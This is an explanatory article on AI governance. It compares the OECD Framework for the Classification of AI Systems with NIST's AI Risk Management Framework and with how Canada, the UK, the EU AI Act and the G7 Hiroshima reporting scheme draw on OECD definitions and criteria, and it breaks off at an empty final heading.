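# The OECD AI Classification Framework, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and Other National Regimes

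## What the OECD framework describes

The *OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* is a tool for describing an artificial intelligence (AI) system in the setting where people use it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 member countries, published it in February 2022 for policy makers, regulators and legislators. It has 37 criteria grouped under five headings, which the OECD calls dimensions: People and Planet, Economic Context, Data and Input, AI Model, and Task and Output. Applying the criteria to a system produces a profile of who uses it, whom it affects, what data it runs on, how its model works and how much it does without a human. In January 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adapted the dimensions for its own AI Risk Management Framework. Other governments have also drawn on OECD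 work, though often on a different part of it.

### Three OECD products

The OECD AI Principles, which are nearly three years older than the classification framework, form the body of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Five of the ten principles set out values for everyone who builds or runs AI: inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency and explainability, robustness and safety, and accountability. The other five are recommendations to governments on matters such as research funding, the labour market and international co-operation. The OECD revised the text in May 2024, partly to deal with misinformation and misuse. A Recommendation is a political commitment with no legal force. By December 2023, the 38 OECD members and eight non-member countries had committed to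 this one.

The same Recommendation defines an AI system in its opening list of terms. The 2019 definition covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The OECD rewrote it in November 2023. An AI system is now a "machine-based system" that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Its objectives can be "explicit or implicit", so nobody needs to have written them down. The OECD added "content" to the list of outputs, which makes it clear that the definition includes generative AI, the systems that produce text or images. It also replaced "real" environments with "physical" ones and added a closing sentence saying that systems differ in how much they adapt after deployment.

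The OECD's *Explanatory memorandum on the updated OECD definition of an AI system* (2024) says the definition is meant only to establish what counts as an AI system for the purposes of the Recommendation. According to the OECD's *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention both adopted the updated definition, whereas NIST used the classification framework. When a law is said to "follow the OECD", it is therefore worth checking which OECD text is meant.

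Once the definition has established that something is an AI system, the classification framework is used to describe what sort of system it is and where it operates. The Principles, by contrast, concern conduct. The framework has a lower status than the Recommendation because it is a report, not something countries adhere to. The OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy approved it in January 2022.

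The three products are not fully consistent. OECD's *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022) predates the 2023 definition and uses a modified version of the old one. It omits the words "or decisions" from the list of outputs, on the ground that AI systems do not decide anything and that decisions are for humans to make. The 2023 definition still lists decisions among the outputs.

The working group behind the framework had more than 60 experts and met from early 2020. Its co-chairs were Marko Grobelnik of the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic. OECD staff under Karine Perset led the drafting. The OECD thanks Elham Tabassi of NIST and several European Commission officials among the contributors. The Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021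 and NIST was already working on risk management, so people from both institutions helped shape the OECD's vocabulary while their own texts were in preparation. Later resemblances between those texts and the framework may therefore reflect influence in both directions.

### The five dimensions

A two-page OECD summary (2022) lists all 37 criteria, each with its question. There are 6 for People and Planet, 6 for Economic Context, 9 for Data and Input, 11 for AI Model and 5 for Task and Output. More than half of the criteria concern data and models, although the OECD places People and Planet at the centre of its diagram.

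People and Planet covers the people who use the system or are affected by it. One criterion is the competence of users, who may be amateurs, trained practitioners or AI experts. Another is optionality, which is whether people can opt out of the system's output, challenge it or have it reversed. People and Planet also includes checklists of human rights and aspects of well-being that the output might affect.

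Economic Context covers the industrial sector in which a system is used, based on an existing international classification of economic activities. It also covers how widely the system is used, from a pilot project to deployment across countries and sectors, and whether a breakdown would disrupt essential services. A system used in a critical sector is not necessarily critical itself. For example, the OECD does not regard software that tracks hospital staff's working hours as critical.

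Provenance is the most detailed criterion under Data and Input. Data may come from experts who write rules, people who knowingly provide it, observing people's behaviour, simulation, or calculations on other data, as credit scores do. A separate criterion records how easily someone could link personal data to a named individual.

The AI Model dimension is the most technical. It covers whether the model is symbolic (running on rules written by humans), statistical (finding patterns in data) or a hybrid, and whether it keeps learning in use. It also covers who developed and maintains the model, which bears directly on who is responsible for its risks. If a developer offers one universal model to many customers, the OECD considers that developer best placed to manage most of those risks. If a customer retrains the model, much of the responsibility is likely to move to the customer.

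The Task and Output dimension covers what the system does. The OECD distinguishes seven tasks, including recognition, forecasting and personalisation, and four levels of autonomy. A system with no autonomy only advises. At the low level it acts if a human agrees, at the medium level it acts unless a human vetoes, and at the high level it acts without human involvement.

Most criteria come with a short passage, headed "Why does this matter?", that links the criterion to one or more of the OECD AI Principles. Optionality, for instance, is a fact about a system, and the Principles give the reason it matters.

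The OECD acknowledges that some of the facts are hard to obtain. It puts 13 of the 37 criteria in curly brackets, to be answered only where "objective and consistent information is available", and 11 of those 13 fall in the three technical dimensions. Data quality is one of the bracketed criteria, even though the same report treats unrepresentative data as a threat to both fairness and safety.

### Lifecycle, actors, and the lab and the field

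The AI system lifecycle comes from the Recommendation, but the classification framework sets it out more simply. In 2019 the OECD listed four phases, the first of which combined design, data and model-building. The 2022 report separates these and gives six phases in a single list: planning and designing the system, collecting and processing data, building and using the model, verifying and validating it, deploying the system, and operating and monitoring it. The phases need not follow that order, and developers often return to an earlier one. The OECD later called the single list "substantively the same but clearer". In 2024 it put a single list into the Recommendation and added retirement of the system as a seventh phase.

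AI actors are the people and organisations that play an active part in this lifecycle, including those that deploy or operate a system. Stakeholders are a wider group that includes everyone the system affects. For example, a loan applicant is a stakeholder in a bank's scoring system but not an AI actor. The OECD matches lifecycle phases and actors to the dimensions as follows, and notes that its list of actors is only illustrative.

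| Dimension | Lifecycle phase | Main actors or stakeholders |
|---|---|---|
| People and Planet | No phase of its own | End-users and affected stakeholders |
| Economic Context | Planning and design; operating and monitoring | System operators |
| Data and Input | Collecting and processing data | Data collectors and processors |
| AI Model | Building and using the model; verifying and validating | Developers and modellers |
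| Task and Output | Deployment | System integrators |

The match is meant to establish who is accountable for a problem. If the problem lies in the training data, the table shows who gathered, cleaned and labelled it. The match is much less useful for the people in the top row, because they mostly live with the results of what others did in the phases below.

The report also distinguishes AI "in the lab", meaning conception and development before deployment, from AI "in the field", meaning use after deployment. In the lab, only the Data and Input, AI Model, and Task and Output dimensions apply, because a model that has not been deployed has no users and affects no sector. Information from this stage suits rules that a system must meet in advance. In the field, all five dimensions apply, and the information suits monitoring and correction. The OECD points out that a forecasting algorithm raises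 different policy questions when it is used to plan deliveries than when it is used to screen job applicants, although the task is the same.

Classifications can therefore go out of date, because a system in the field may spread to new users, receive new data or gain abilities. Planning and design also fit awkwardly into the scheme. They belong to Economic Context, which the OECD treats as a field dimension, yet planning happens well before a system reaches the field. The OECD considers the planning phase critical, because decisions made then can prevent failures in the other dimensions.

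### A credit-scoring system, classified

The 2022 report classifies four systems in full. The simplest is a credit-scoring system, which helps a bank judge whether an applicant is likely to repay a loan. The OECD describes it as combining rules written by people with records of past payments to produce a score.

In People and Planet, the OECD classes the user, a bank employee, as an amateur, meaning someone with no training. The affected stakeholders are the bank and consumers, who cannot opt out. The system may affect equality and non-discrimination, the right to property, economic and social rights, and the rule of law. It may also affect several aspects of well-being, including health and work-life balance. Whether it could replace human workers depends on how the bank deploys it.

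Under Economic Context, the system falls in the finance and insurance sector. The bank uses it for profit, in sales and customer service. The system is broadly deployed, its technology is fully mature, and a disruption would affect essential services.

Under Data and Input, the data are personal and proprietary, and they identify the individual. They come from experts, the applicant, observed payments and other scores. Gender counts as static data, salary as occasionally updated data, and daily payments as real-time data. The data are structured, in a standard format and appropriate to the purpose, but their quality is listed as "unknown".

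The AI Model is a proprietary hybrid that learns from data with the help of human rules and keeps changing in use as new data arrive. Depending on the context, its users, the bank's employees, may or may not have information that lets them understand its outputs.

Under Task and Output, the system forecasts and reasons with structured knowledge. Its autonomy is low, so it acts only if a human agrees. Methods exist for evaluating its results.

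A regulator could learn from this profile that nobody can opt out, that the data identify the person, that the model keeps changing, and that a fundamental right may be at stake. These facts come from three dimensions, and a description of the algorithm alone would have included only the changing model.

Some of the answers are odd, however. The checklist for well-being includes housing and income, which a loan decision most obviously affects, but the OECD's answer lists neither. Elsewhere, the report lists the regulator that oversees financial stability as an affected stakeholder, but the worked example omits it. The core application area is given as "human language technologies", although the system runs on structured payment data. The OECD gave these answers about a familiar kind of system, so someone new to the framework can hardly expect to do better on a new one.

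### What the OECD left out

The classification framework only describes systems. The OECD states that the framework does not address governance, whether of a company, an institution or a single system. It also leaves out military uses, compliance, enforcement and measures to reduce risk. In the credit example, the profile would be the same whether the bank tested its model for bias every week or never.

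The framework does not assign risk levels. It says that applications should fall into a small number of levels and cites the four in the European Commission's proposal: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. But it leaves the method for assigning them to later work, and the OECD's launch announcement presented the framework as groundwork for a future risk assessment.

The report describes three criteria as typical for setting a risk level: how serious and probable the harm is, how many people it reaches, and whether they have a choice. The classification framework already records breadth of deployment and optionality, but on harm it records only whether an effect is possible, so severity and probability remained to be assessed. A scoring system that wrongly refused a handful of applicants would get the same entry for non-discrimination, "possible impact", as one that wrongly refused a whole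 district.

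## What NIST took, changed and left out

The OECD left for later the work of judging how serious a risk is and deciding what to do about it. US law had already given that work to NIST. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which took effect on 1 January 2021, directed NIST to develop what its *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* calls "a risk-mitigation framework for deploying AI systems". NIST released the resulting *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* on 26 January 2023. The framework is voluntary. Any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI may follow it in whole or in part, and NIST imposes no penalty on an organisation that ignores it.

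The working part of the AI RMF is its Core, which has four functions. Govern covers the policies, roles and culture of the whole organisation. The organisation uses Map to work out what a system is for, where it will run and what could go wrong, Measure to test and track those risks, and Manage to decide how to respond to them. Each function has numbered categories and subcategories, such as Map 5.1. NIST expects most users to set up Govern first, go on to Map, and return to earlier steps as they learn more (*AI RMF Core*, 2023).

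### From concept paper to version 1.0

NIST asked the public for information in July 2021, held a workshop that October and published its *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) on 13 December. The paper already contains all four functions, although Govern comes last. NIST modelled the structure on its earlier frameworks for cybersecurity and privacy. The paper does not mention the OECD, and it uses an AI lifecycle that NIST drew up itself, with four stages: pre-design, design and development, test and evaluation, and deployment.

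Two months later the OECD published its classification framework. NIST issued a first draft, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), on 17 March 2022. Its chapter on who should use the framework sorts people into four groups: those who build, buy or deploy AI, those who operate or evaluate it, outside bodies such as trade and advocacy groups, and the general public. The chapter uses none of the OECD's dimensions. The draft also has its own definition of AI, "algorithmic processes that learn from data". Read strictly, this would have excluded systems that run entirely on rules written by people, which the OECD counts as AI. The draft does refer to the OECD in a table that matches NIST's vocabulary with that of the OECD Recommendation, the EU's proposed AI Act and a US executive order.

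NIST added the dimensions in its second draft of 18 August 2022, also titled *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022). In the same draft, it added the OECD's definition of AI actors and an adapted version of the OECD's definition of an AI system. FedScoop's report on the draft, *NIST releases expanded artificial intelligence risk management framework draft*, mentioned the new tie to the OECD lifecycle among the main additions.

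The four functions therefore predate the published OECD framework. NIST staff very likely knew of the OECD's work, since one of them contributed to it and the OECD had released an early version, with only four dimensions, for public comment (OECD, 2021). But the concept paper shows no trace of that work. NIST added the OECD material later, mostly to describe who its method was for.

### The borrowed texts

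NIST credits its definition of an AI system to the OECD's 2019 Recommendation and ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terminology. The wording changed twice before NIST released version 1.0.

| Element | OECD Recommendation, 2019 | NIST second draft, August 2022 | AI RMF 1.0, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | "machine-based system" | "engineered or machine-based system" | As in the second draft |
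| Its objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "human-defined objectives" | "objectives" |
| What it does | "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | As in the second draft |
| What it influences | "real or virtual environments" | The same | The same |
| Autonomy | "varying levels of autonomy" | The same | The same |

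The most substantive change is the removal of "human-defined", because a system can now fall under the definition even if nobody set its objectives. The OECD made a similar change ten months later, when it allowed for implicit objectives, and it also adopted the phrase "generate outputs". It is hard to tell whether the OECD followed NIST or both were responding to the same technology.

NIST also kept the word "decisions", which the OECD had deliberately cut from the definition in its classification framework. So NIST took its definition from the Recommendation, though it took the dimensions from the classification framework.

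NIST quotes its definition of AI actors word for word from a third OECD text, the 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence in Society*. The definition begins with "those who play an active role in the AI system lifecycle", but NIST later applies the term more loosely than the definition allows.

The last item NIST took from the OECD is a circular diagram, which appears as Figure 2 in the *Audience* chapter of the AI RMF (NIST, 2023). People and Planet is at the centre, surrounded by four more dimensions and an outer ring showing the stages of the lifecycle. Data and Input, AI Model, and Task and Output have the same names as in the OECD's report. NIST describes the dimensions as "slightly modified", which is fair for the drawing but understates how much their purpose changed.

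### What NIST changed

NIST renamed Economic Context to Application Context, explaining that it wanted to generalise the setting in which a system operates. This suits a framework meant for every sector. The new name also removes an oddity in the OECD's scheme, which put planning in a dimension that applied only once a system was in use. An organisation can describe an intended application before the system exists, which is when NIST wants risk management to start. However, the diagram no longer prompts anyone to record the industrial sector or ask whether a breakdown would disrupt essential services. The Map function reintroduces the setting in general terms, but without the OECD's list of sectors.

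The OECD has one lifecycle phase for verifying and validating a system, and places it under AI Model. NIST changed this by spreading test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) across the whole lifecycle, with specialists involved at every stage. They compare the system with legal, ethical and social norms as well as technical ones. NIST did this because regular testing lets an organisation correct a system midway through development and keep managing it after release. Testing had a smaller role in earlier versions of the framework. It was one of four stages in the concept paper, and the job of one group of people in the first draft.

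In version 1.0 NIST also separates the people who build and use models from those who verify and validate them, because people who have built a model are poorly placed to find its faults. The OECD's table puts both activities under AI Model and assigns them to developers and modellers. NIST calls the separation a best practice, and the framework as a whole is voluntary. Under Measure 1.3 of the Core, regular assessments likewise involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers.

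NIST's first draft had drawn a related complaint because it put operators and evaluators in a single group. Chris McClean of the consultancy Avanade objected in notes on the draft that this grouping seemed to place most of the risk in development. He argued that with facial recognition, the risk may lie in how people operate the system, which puts an operator in a very different position from an auditor. NIST had dropped the group by August, though it may have had other reasons for doing so.

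NIST changed the People and Planet dimension most. The OECD uses it to record facts about a system, such as whether people can opt out and which rights it may affect, while NIST uses it to name a group of people to consult. The "primary" audience of the AI RMF is those who design, deploy, evaluate and manage AI. The People and Planet group is a separate audience that informs them by explaining the context, supplying norms, proposing limits on what a system may do and discussing trade-offs between values.

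NIST's list for this second audience includes trade associations, standards bodies, researchers, environmental groups, end users and "potentially impacted individuals and communities". This puts a rejected loan applicant in the same group as the banks' trade association, whereas the first draft gave the general public a separate group. NIST also calls everyone in this audience an AI actor, although the definition it quotes requires an active part in the AI lifecycle. The applicant has no such part and, in the OECD's terms, is only a stakeholder.

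The change gives affected people a say, though a weak one, which the OECD's criteria do not. Under Measure 1.3, an organisation consults affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so the organisation that creates the risk also decides how much consultation is needed.

### The dimensions without the criteria

The OECD's statement that NIST used the classification framework needs some qualification. In version 1.0, NIST describes the OECD's work as a framework for "classifying AI lifecycle activities". In the second draft, the phrase was "classifying AI actors and their AI lifecycle activities". But the OECD set out to classify AI systems. Its framework's title refers to the classification of AI systems, and in its 2021 consultation it asked whether people could use the core criteria to classify them "consistently & reliably".

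An official can use the OECD's framework to record how two credit-scoring systems differ. NIST's diagram doesn't support that comparison because NIST does not reproduce the 37 criteria, and the dimensions alone are not enough to distinguish one system from another. A manager can instead use the diagram to find out which people should be involved at each stage.

The criteria would fit in the Core under Map 2, which reads "Categorization of the AI system is performed". Under its three subcategories, the organisation defines the system's tasks and the methods behind them, documents the limits of the system's knowledge and how humans will oversee its output, and records how it selected data and designed its tests. Much of this overlaps with the OECD's three technical dimensions. NIST's concept paper had no such category among its examples, so NIST added this one after December 2021, possibly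 with the OECD's work in mind. But Map 2 does not cite the OECD or refer the user to its criteria.

The Playbook, NIST's online companion of suggested actions for each subcategory, does cite the OECD framework. Its *Govern* page lists the framework last of eleven references under Govern 1.4, which concerns transparent policies and documentation. Earlier references include works on model cards and datasheets, which are standard forms for documenting models and data. The placement is sensible because an OECD profile is a kind of documentation, but a reader could easily use the whole AI RMF without noticing the citation.

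NIST used the classification framework to describe the AI lifecycle and the people involved in it. Anyone who wants to classify a system still needs the OECD's own report.

### Risk language and the crosswalk

The AI RMF takes its risk vocabulary from other sources. NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. The idea that those consequences can be good as well as bad is adapted from ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management. For harmful events, NIST adapted the wording of Circular A-130, a policy on federal information from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). "Risk tolerance", meaning how much risk an organisation is ready to bear, comes from ISO Guide 73. The OECD's framework lacks these concepts. NIST first cited ISO 31000 in the concept paper.

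NIST connects its work to the OECD AI Principles through a crosswalk, a table that matches the terms of one framework with those of another. The AI RMF lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, which can be summarized as reliability, safety, security, accountability, explainability, privacy and fairness. The first two drafts included a table matching NIST's list at the time to the OECD Recommendation and other policy documents. For version 1.0, NIST moved the table into a separate two-page document, the *Crosswalk*, and issued it in January 2023 as a draft for comment.

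Some rows match closely, such as the one where NIST's "Safe" corresponds to "Safe; Safety" in the Recommendation. The match is looser for "Fair – with Harmful Bias Managed", which corresponds to "Human-centered values and fairness", a principle that also covers human rights, privacy and autonomy. A company that had tested its model for bias would have addressed NIST's entry but only part of the OECD's.

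The table also omits any OECD principle with no counterpart among NIST's seven characteristics, because it starts from those characteristics and looks for matching OECD terms. It therefore leaves out inclusive growth and well-being, the first of the OECD's five values. The crosswalk covers the OECD Recommendation, not the classification framework, so it doesn't show someone who has completed an OECD classification where the answers belong in the AI RMF.

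### The credit-scoring system under Map

An organisation can make that connection itself. Suppose the bank in the OECD's credit-scoring example already has its profile and is starting the Map function.

| Map category | What the OECD profile supplies | What the bank must add |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1: context | Sector, purpose, users and affected consumers | Lending law, applicants' expectations and the bank's own risk tolerance |
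| Map 2: categorisation | A hybrid model that forecasts and acts only if a human agrees | The limits of the model's knowledge, and whether its data are representative |
| Map 3: benefits and costs | Users without training | The cost of wrong scores, and a way to make staff proficient |
| Map 4: components | Other scores among the inputs | Who produces those scores, and what legal and technical risks come with them |
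| Map 5: impacts | Rights and aspects of well-being that the system may affect | The likelihood and size of each impact |

The profile saves the bank a good deal of work in the first two rows, but it also exposes gaps. The OECD listed the quality of the data as "unknown", which is acceptable in a classification. Under Map 2.3, however, the bank has to consider whether the data are representative and suitable, so someone has to investigate their quality.

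Risk management goes furthest beyond classification in Map 5. The OECD's profile records only that an impact is possible. Under Map 5.1, the bank estimates the likelihood and size of each impact, using evidence such as past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. In the Playbook, NIST describes a typical approach of multiplying impact by likelihood and placing the score on a scale, such as red, amber and green. A handful of wrong refusals would then probably get a different colour from wrong refusals across a whole district, although the OECD's entry for both is the same.

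With this information the bank makes a first decision on whether to go ahead. If it does, it evaluates the system for bias under Measure 2.11 and monitors its behaviour in operation under Measure 2.4, which matters because the model keeps changing as new payments arrive. Under Manage it decides which risks to deal with first and how. The OECD's profile recorded that consumers could not opt out of the system. NIST's Playbook suggests establishing ways for people to opt out and to contest an outcome.

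NIST states that the AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so the bank must look elsewhere to decide whether a risk is acceptable. NIST leaves that to law, sector rules or, where neither exists, the organisation. Two banks with identical profiles and error rates could reach opposite decisions and, as long as both obeyed the law, both could say that they had followed the AI RMF. NIST also left the assignment of risk levels, which the OECD had deferred to later work, to the user.

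### The revision

NIST planned to formally review the AI RMF by 2028, but the White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, prompted an earlier revision. According to a notice now posted above the online version of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the plan tasked the agency with removing references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change.

The request most clearly applies to Govern 3 in the Core, under which organisations prioritise "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes". It probably also applies to Map 1.2, on teams that reflect demographic diversity. Measure 2.12 covers the environmental impact of training models but does not mention climate change by name, so the request may or may not apply to it. On misinformation, the request moves the United States away from the OECD, which revised its Recommendation in 2024 partly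 to address the subject.

The OECD diagram is not on the list of things to remove. People and Planet, the dimension at its centre, is more likely to be changed than the rest because NIST describes it as representing human rights and the well-being of society and the planet. NIST could rename or shrink this dimension and keep the lifecycle and the other four dimensions.

During 2026 NIST put a banner on its web pages saying that "a revised version is in progress", and its main page for the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, carried a similar notice. NIST will update the Playbook only after it has revised the framework. Meanwhile it has continued to build on version 1.0, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile that adapts the framework to critical infrastructure. NIST's *Super intelligence*, a 2017 topic page that the agency has since renamed, still listed the AI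 RMF under its old name after an update on 30 September 2026.

No draft of the revision appears to be public as of early December 2026, so it is not yet clear whether it will keep the OECD's dimensions. Version 1.0, which includes the diagram, remains the current text until NIST publishes the revision.

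## How Canada, the United Kingdom, the European Union and the G7 use OECD work

NIST adopted the dimensions of the OECD classification framework but not its criteria. Governments elsewhere have used OECD work on AI in three main ways. Some have adopted the OECD definition of an AI system so that their laws cover roughly the same technology as other countries' laws. An agency may use the classification framework's criteria to describe or sort real systems. Governments can also rely on the OECD to run a process for them, such as collecting reports from companies.

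The European Union adopted the OECD's definition of AI, and Canada tried to. The G7 relies on the OECD to run a reporting scheme. Of the four, only the United Kingdom is documented as having used the criteria in the OECD's classification framework, and there is little documentation of that use.

### Canada

Canada was classifying its own automated systems before the OECD's expert group first met. Under the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, a federal department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using a system to make or support decisions about people. The assessment is a scored questionnaire about the project, the algorithm, the decision, its effects and the data. A second set of questions covers safeguards such as consultation and bias testing, and earning at least 80% of the points on these reduces the impact score by 15%.

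The result places the system at one of four levels. At Level I the effects are small, brief and reversible, and at Level IV they are very large and permanent. Duties such as peer review and explanation become stricter as the level rises. A human must make the final decision at the top two levels.

Many of the questions resemble the OECD's criteria.

| Subject | Canadian assessment | OECD classification framework |
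|---|---|---|
| Role of humans | Whether the system assists a decision-maker or replaces one | Four levels of autonomy |
| Redress | Whether people can challenge the decision | Whether people can opt out, or challenge or reverse the output |
| Openness of the model | Whether the algorithm is a trade secret or hard to explain | Whether information is available and the model is proprietary |
| Data | Personal information, sources and unstructured data | Much the same subjects |
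| Jobs | Effects on the number and roles of staff | Whether the system could automate human tasks |
| Effects on people | How large, how lasting and how reversible | Whether an effect is possible |

The OECD framework and the Canadian assessment differ in the last row. The OECD left severity for later work, while Canada had already built it into the score. A department that filled in an OECD profile would have many of the facts it needed for the Canadian assessment, but would still have to judge how badly a wrong decision could hurt someone.

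Because the assessment came first, these questions cannot have come from the classification framework. The assessment could have influenced the framework, however. In the 2022 framework, the OECD names Benoit Deshaies of the Canadian government among those who gave "particularly noteworthy" written feedback in the 2021 consultation. It also says that it revised the draft significantly in response to comments, but does not record what Deshaies recommended or which changes resulted. There is no documented case of a Canadian federal body using the OECD's criteria to classify a system.

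Canada tried to adopt the OECD definition in a separate project, the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The government introduced it in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, to regulate "high-impact" systems in the private sector. The Act's original definition listed techniques such as neural networks and genetic algorithms. In November 2023, the same month the OECD revised its own definition, the innovation minister François-Philippe Champagne proposed a replacement that dropped the list and covered systems that use a model to make inferences and generate output. He presented the change as aligning the Act with the OECD.

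The bill lapsed, along with the new definition, when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Canada entered 2026 with binding rules for its own departments but no general AI statute for companies. The Canadian companies Cohere, TELUS, OpenText and League filed voluntary reports directly with the OECD in 2026 under the G7 scheme described below.

### The United Kingdom

The OECD's 2022 report gives two British health bodies as its example of the classification framework in use, stating that they were "using and adapting" it. One was the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices. The other was the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses whether health technologies work well enough to justify their cost. They wanted help with the early sorting of technologies for NICE's assessment.

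In a post announcing the launch in February 2022, the OECD made the slightly stronger claim that the framework had "already" provided the basis for a UK healthcare classification exercise. The OECD's launch slides (2022) also give NICE as the example of a framework for a single sector. All three statements come from the OECD.

NICE was interested in classification before the framework existed. In *Classification of AI technologies*, Chalkidou, Erskine and colleagues looked for categories that would support this kind of triage. They searched the literature in November 2020, about seven months before the OECD's public consultation. They compared schemes from computer science and patent offices and interviewed two experts from a medical imaging centre at King's College London.

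The experts were sceptical of technical categories, which they called "artificial partitions" because so many products would sit on the boundary between two classes. They preferred sorting by clinical risk and autonomy, which they thought could be measured. Chalkidou and colleagues concluded that a coarse classification was the most practical, partly because machine learning already dominated healthcare AI. A class that contains nearly every product does not help anyone decide what evidence to ask for.

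That finding fits poorly with a framework that focuses so heavily on data and models. The OECD's question about whether a model is symbolic, statistical or hybrid would distinguish between few of the products NICE sees. Its questions about autonomy, and about whether a model keeps changing in use, would be more helpful. The OECD partly recognised this, as its suggestions for health technology standards include clinical records and trial data under Data and Input, and a plan for managing changes after deployment under Task and Output.

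The MHRA and NICE tried the OECD criteria, but it is unclear what they thought of them, and there is no evidence that they kept using them. Neither body appears to have published a triage tool that uses the five dimensions. NICE's evidence standards for digital health products, revised in 2022 to cover AI, sort products into three tiers by intended purpose, which is closer to the coarse scheme that Chalkidou and colleagues recommended than to an OECD profile. The MHRA has since set up a National Commission to advise it on a new regulatory framework for AI in healthcare, which the British Orthopaedic Association's *Reference Materials and NICE* lists as due in 2026.

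In March 2023 the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It describes AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy, rather than by a fixed legal definition, and leaves existing regulators to interpret these characteristics in their own sectors.

The OECD's revised definition also uses both words, but with partly different meanings. The OECD refers to "adaptiveness after deployment", meaning that a system can change while in use. The white paper counts a system as adaptive if its developers trained it on data, whether once or continually. A medical imaging model that its maker trains once and then freezes is therefore adaptive in the British sense but not in the OECD's. The OECD also treats autonomy and adaptiveness as ways AI systems differ from one another, while the British government used them to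 explain why AI needs special attention from regulators.

Like Canada, Britain had no general AI law at the start of 2026. British regulators such as the MHRA apply their own rules, none of which is known to require an OECD classification.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the clearest case of a legislature adopting the OECD definition. Article 3(1) follows the revised definition almost phrase by phrase.

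| Element | OECD definition, 2023 | AI Act, Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | "machine-based system" | The same |
| Objectives | "explicit or implicit objectives" | The same |
| How it works | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | The same |
| Outputs | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | The same |
| What it can influence | "physical or virtual environments" | The same |
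| Autonomy | Systems "vary" in their levels of it | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| Adaptiveness | Systems vary in this too | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |

The only real difference between the OECD and EU definitions is where they mention autonomy and adaptiveness. The OECD mentions them in its closing sentence, while the EU AI Act moved them into the definition itself. Adaptiveness is still optional in the Act, which uses the word "may", but autonomy is now part of the legal test. Under Recital 12, a system needs some degree of independence from human involvement.

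The EU's test probably doesn't exclude a system that only gives advice, even though the OECD classification framework places such a system at the lowest level of autonomy. The EU's test is whether a system can produce an output by itself, while the OECD's levels describe who acts on that output. A credit-scoring system that leaves every decision to bank staff still calculates the score without them.

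The OECD classification framework covers systems that run on human-written rules as symbolic models. Recital 12 of the EU AI Act excludes systems that automatically carry out operations using rules defined only by humans, but it includes systems that draw inferences from knowledge humans have encoded. Some simple rule-based software could therefore have an OECD profile and still fall outside the Act.

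Wording passed in both directions between the OECD and the EU. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 included "content" among a system's outputs, and the OECD added the same word two and a half years later.

The EU did not adopt the OECD classification framework, and no article of the EU AI Act refers to it. The Act also classifies systems, but it does so to assign legal duties. It bans some practices, imposes strict requirements on high-risk systems, requires disclosure for systems such as chatbots, and places few requirements on most others. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can serve many applications.

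For many high-risk systems, the intended purpose determines the tier. Annex III of the Act lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, so the OECD's credit-scoring example would be high-risk for that reason alone. For some listed uses, a provider can avoid the high-risk tier by showing that the system has little influence on decisions, but not if the system profiles people, as credit scoring normally does. The bank's other OECD answers matter once the tier is set. They record whether the data are representative and whether users can understand the output, and the Act sets requirements for both in high-risk systems.

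The Commission has had to interpret the tiers a good deal to make them workable. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission offers draft guidance on risk classification* (2026) describes draft guidelines with examples from healthcare. Under these guidelines, a system that infers a patient's health from physiological signals, such as gait or heart activity, would be high-risk as biometric categorisation. Under the OECD's framework, an official would record the same signals under Data and Input with no legal consequence, because describing the signals does not settle the legal question of how sensitive they are.

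### The G7's code of conduct

The G7 used the OECD differently, by giving it a task. G7 governments started the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, largely in response to generative AI. That October they agreed a voluntary *International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Its 11 actions include evaluating risks across the lifecycle, monitoring systems after release, publishing their limitations, protecting them against theft and attack, and helping users to recognise AI-generated content.

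In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 called on the OECD to find ways of monitoring the voluntary code, according to the summary in *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). Such a code is hard to assess if nobody knows who follows it. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* states that the OECD opened a public reporting scheme on 7 February 2025, after a pilot.

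The first questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 mostly open-ended questions in seven sections. Companies explained how they defined and tested for risks, secured their models, documented capabilities, handled incidents and labelled AI-generated content. The last two sections covered safety research and projects with wider social benefits.

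The OECD publishes the answers in full but does not check whether they are true. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that the organisation is in an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They can remove an organisation that reports falsely or fails to report again within a year. Being listed is not an endorsement or a certificate of compliance with the code.

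### What the reports show

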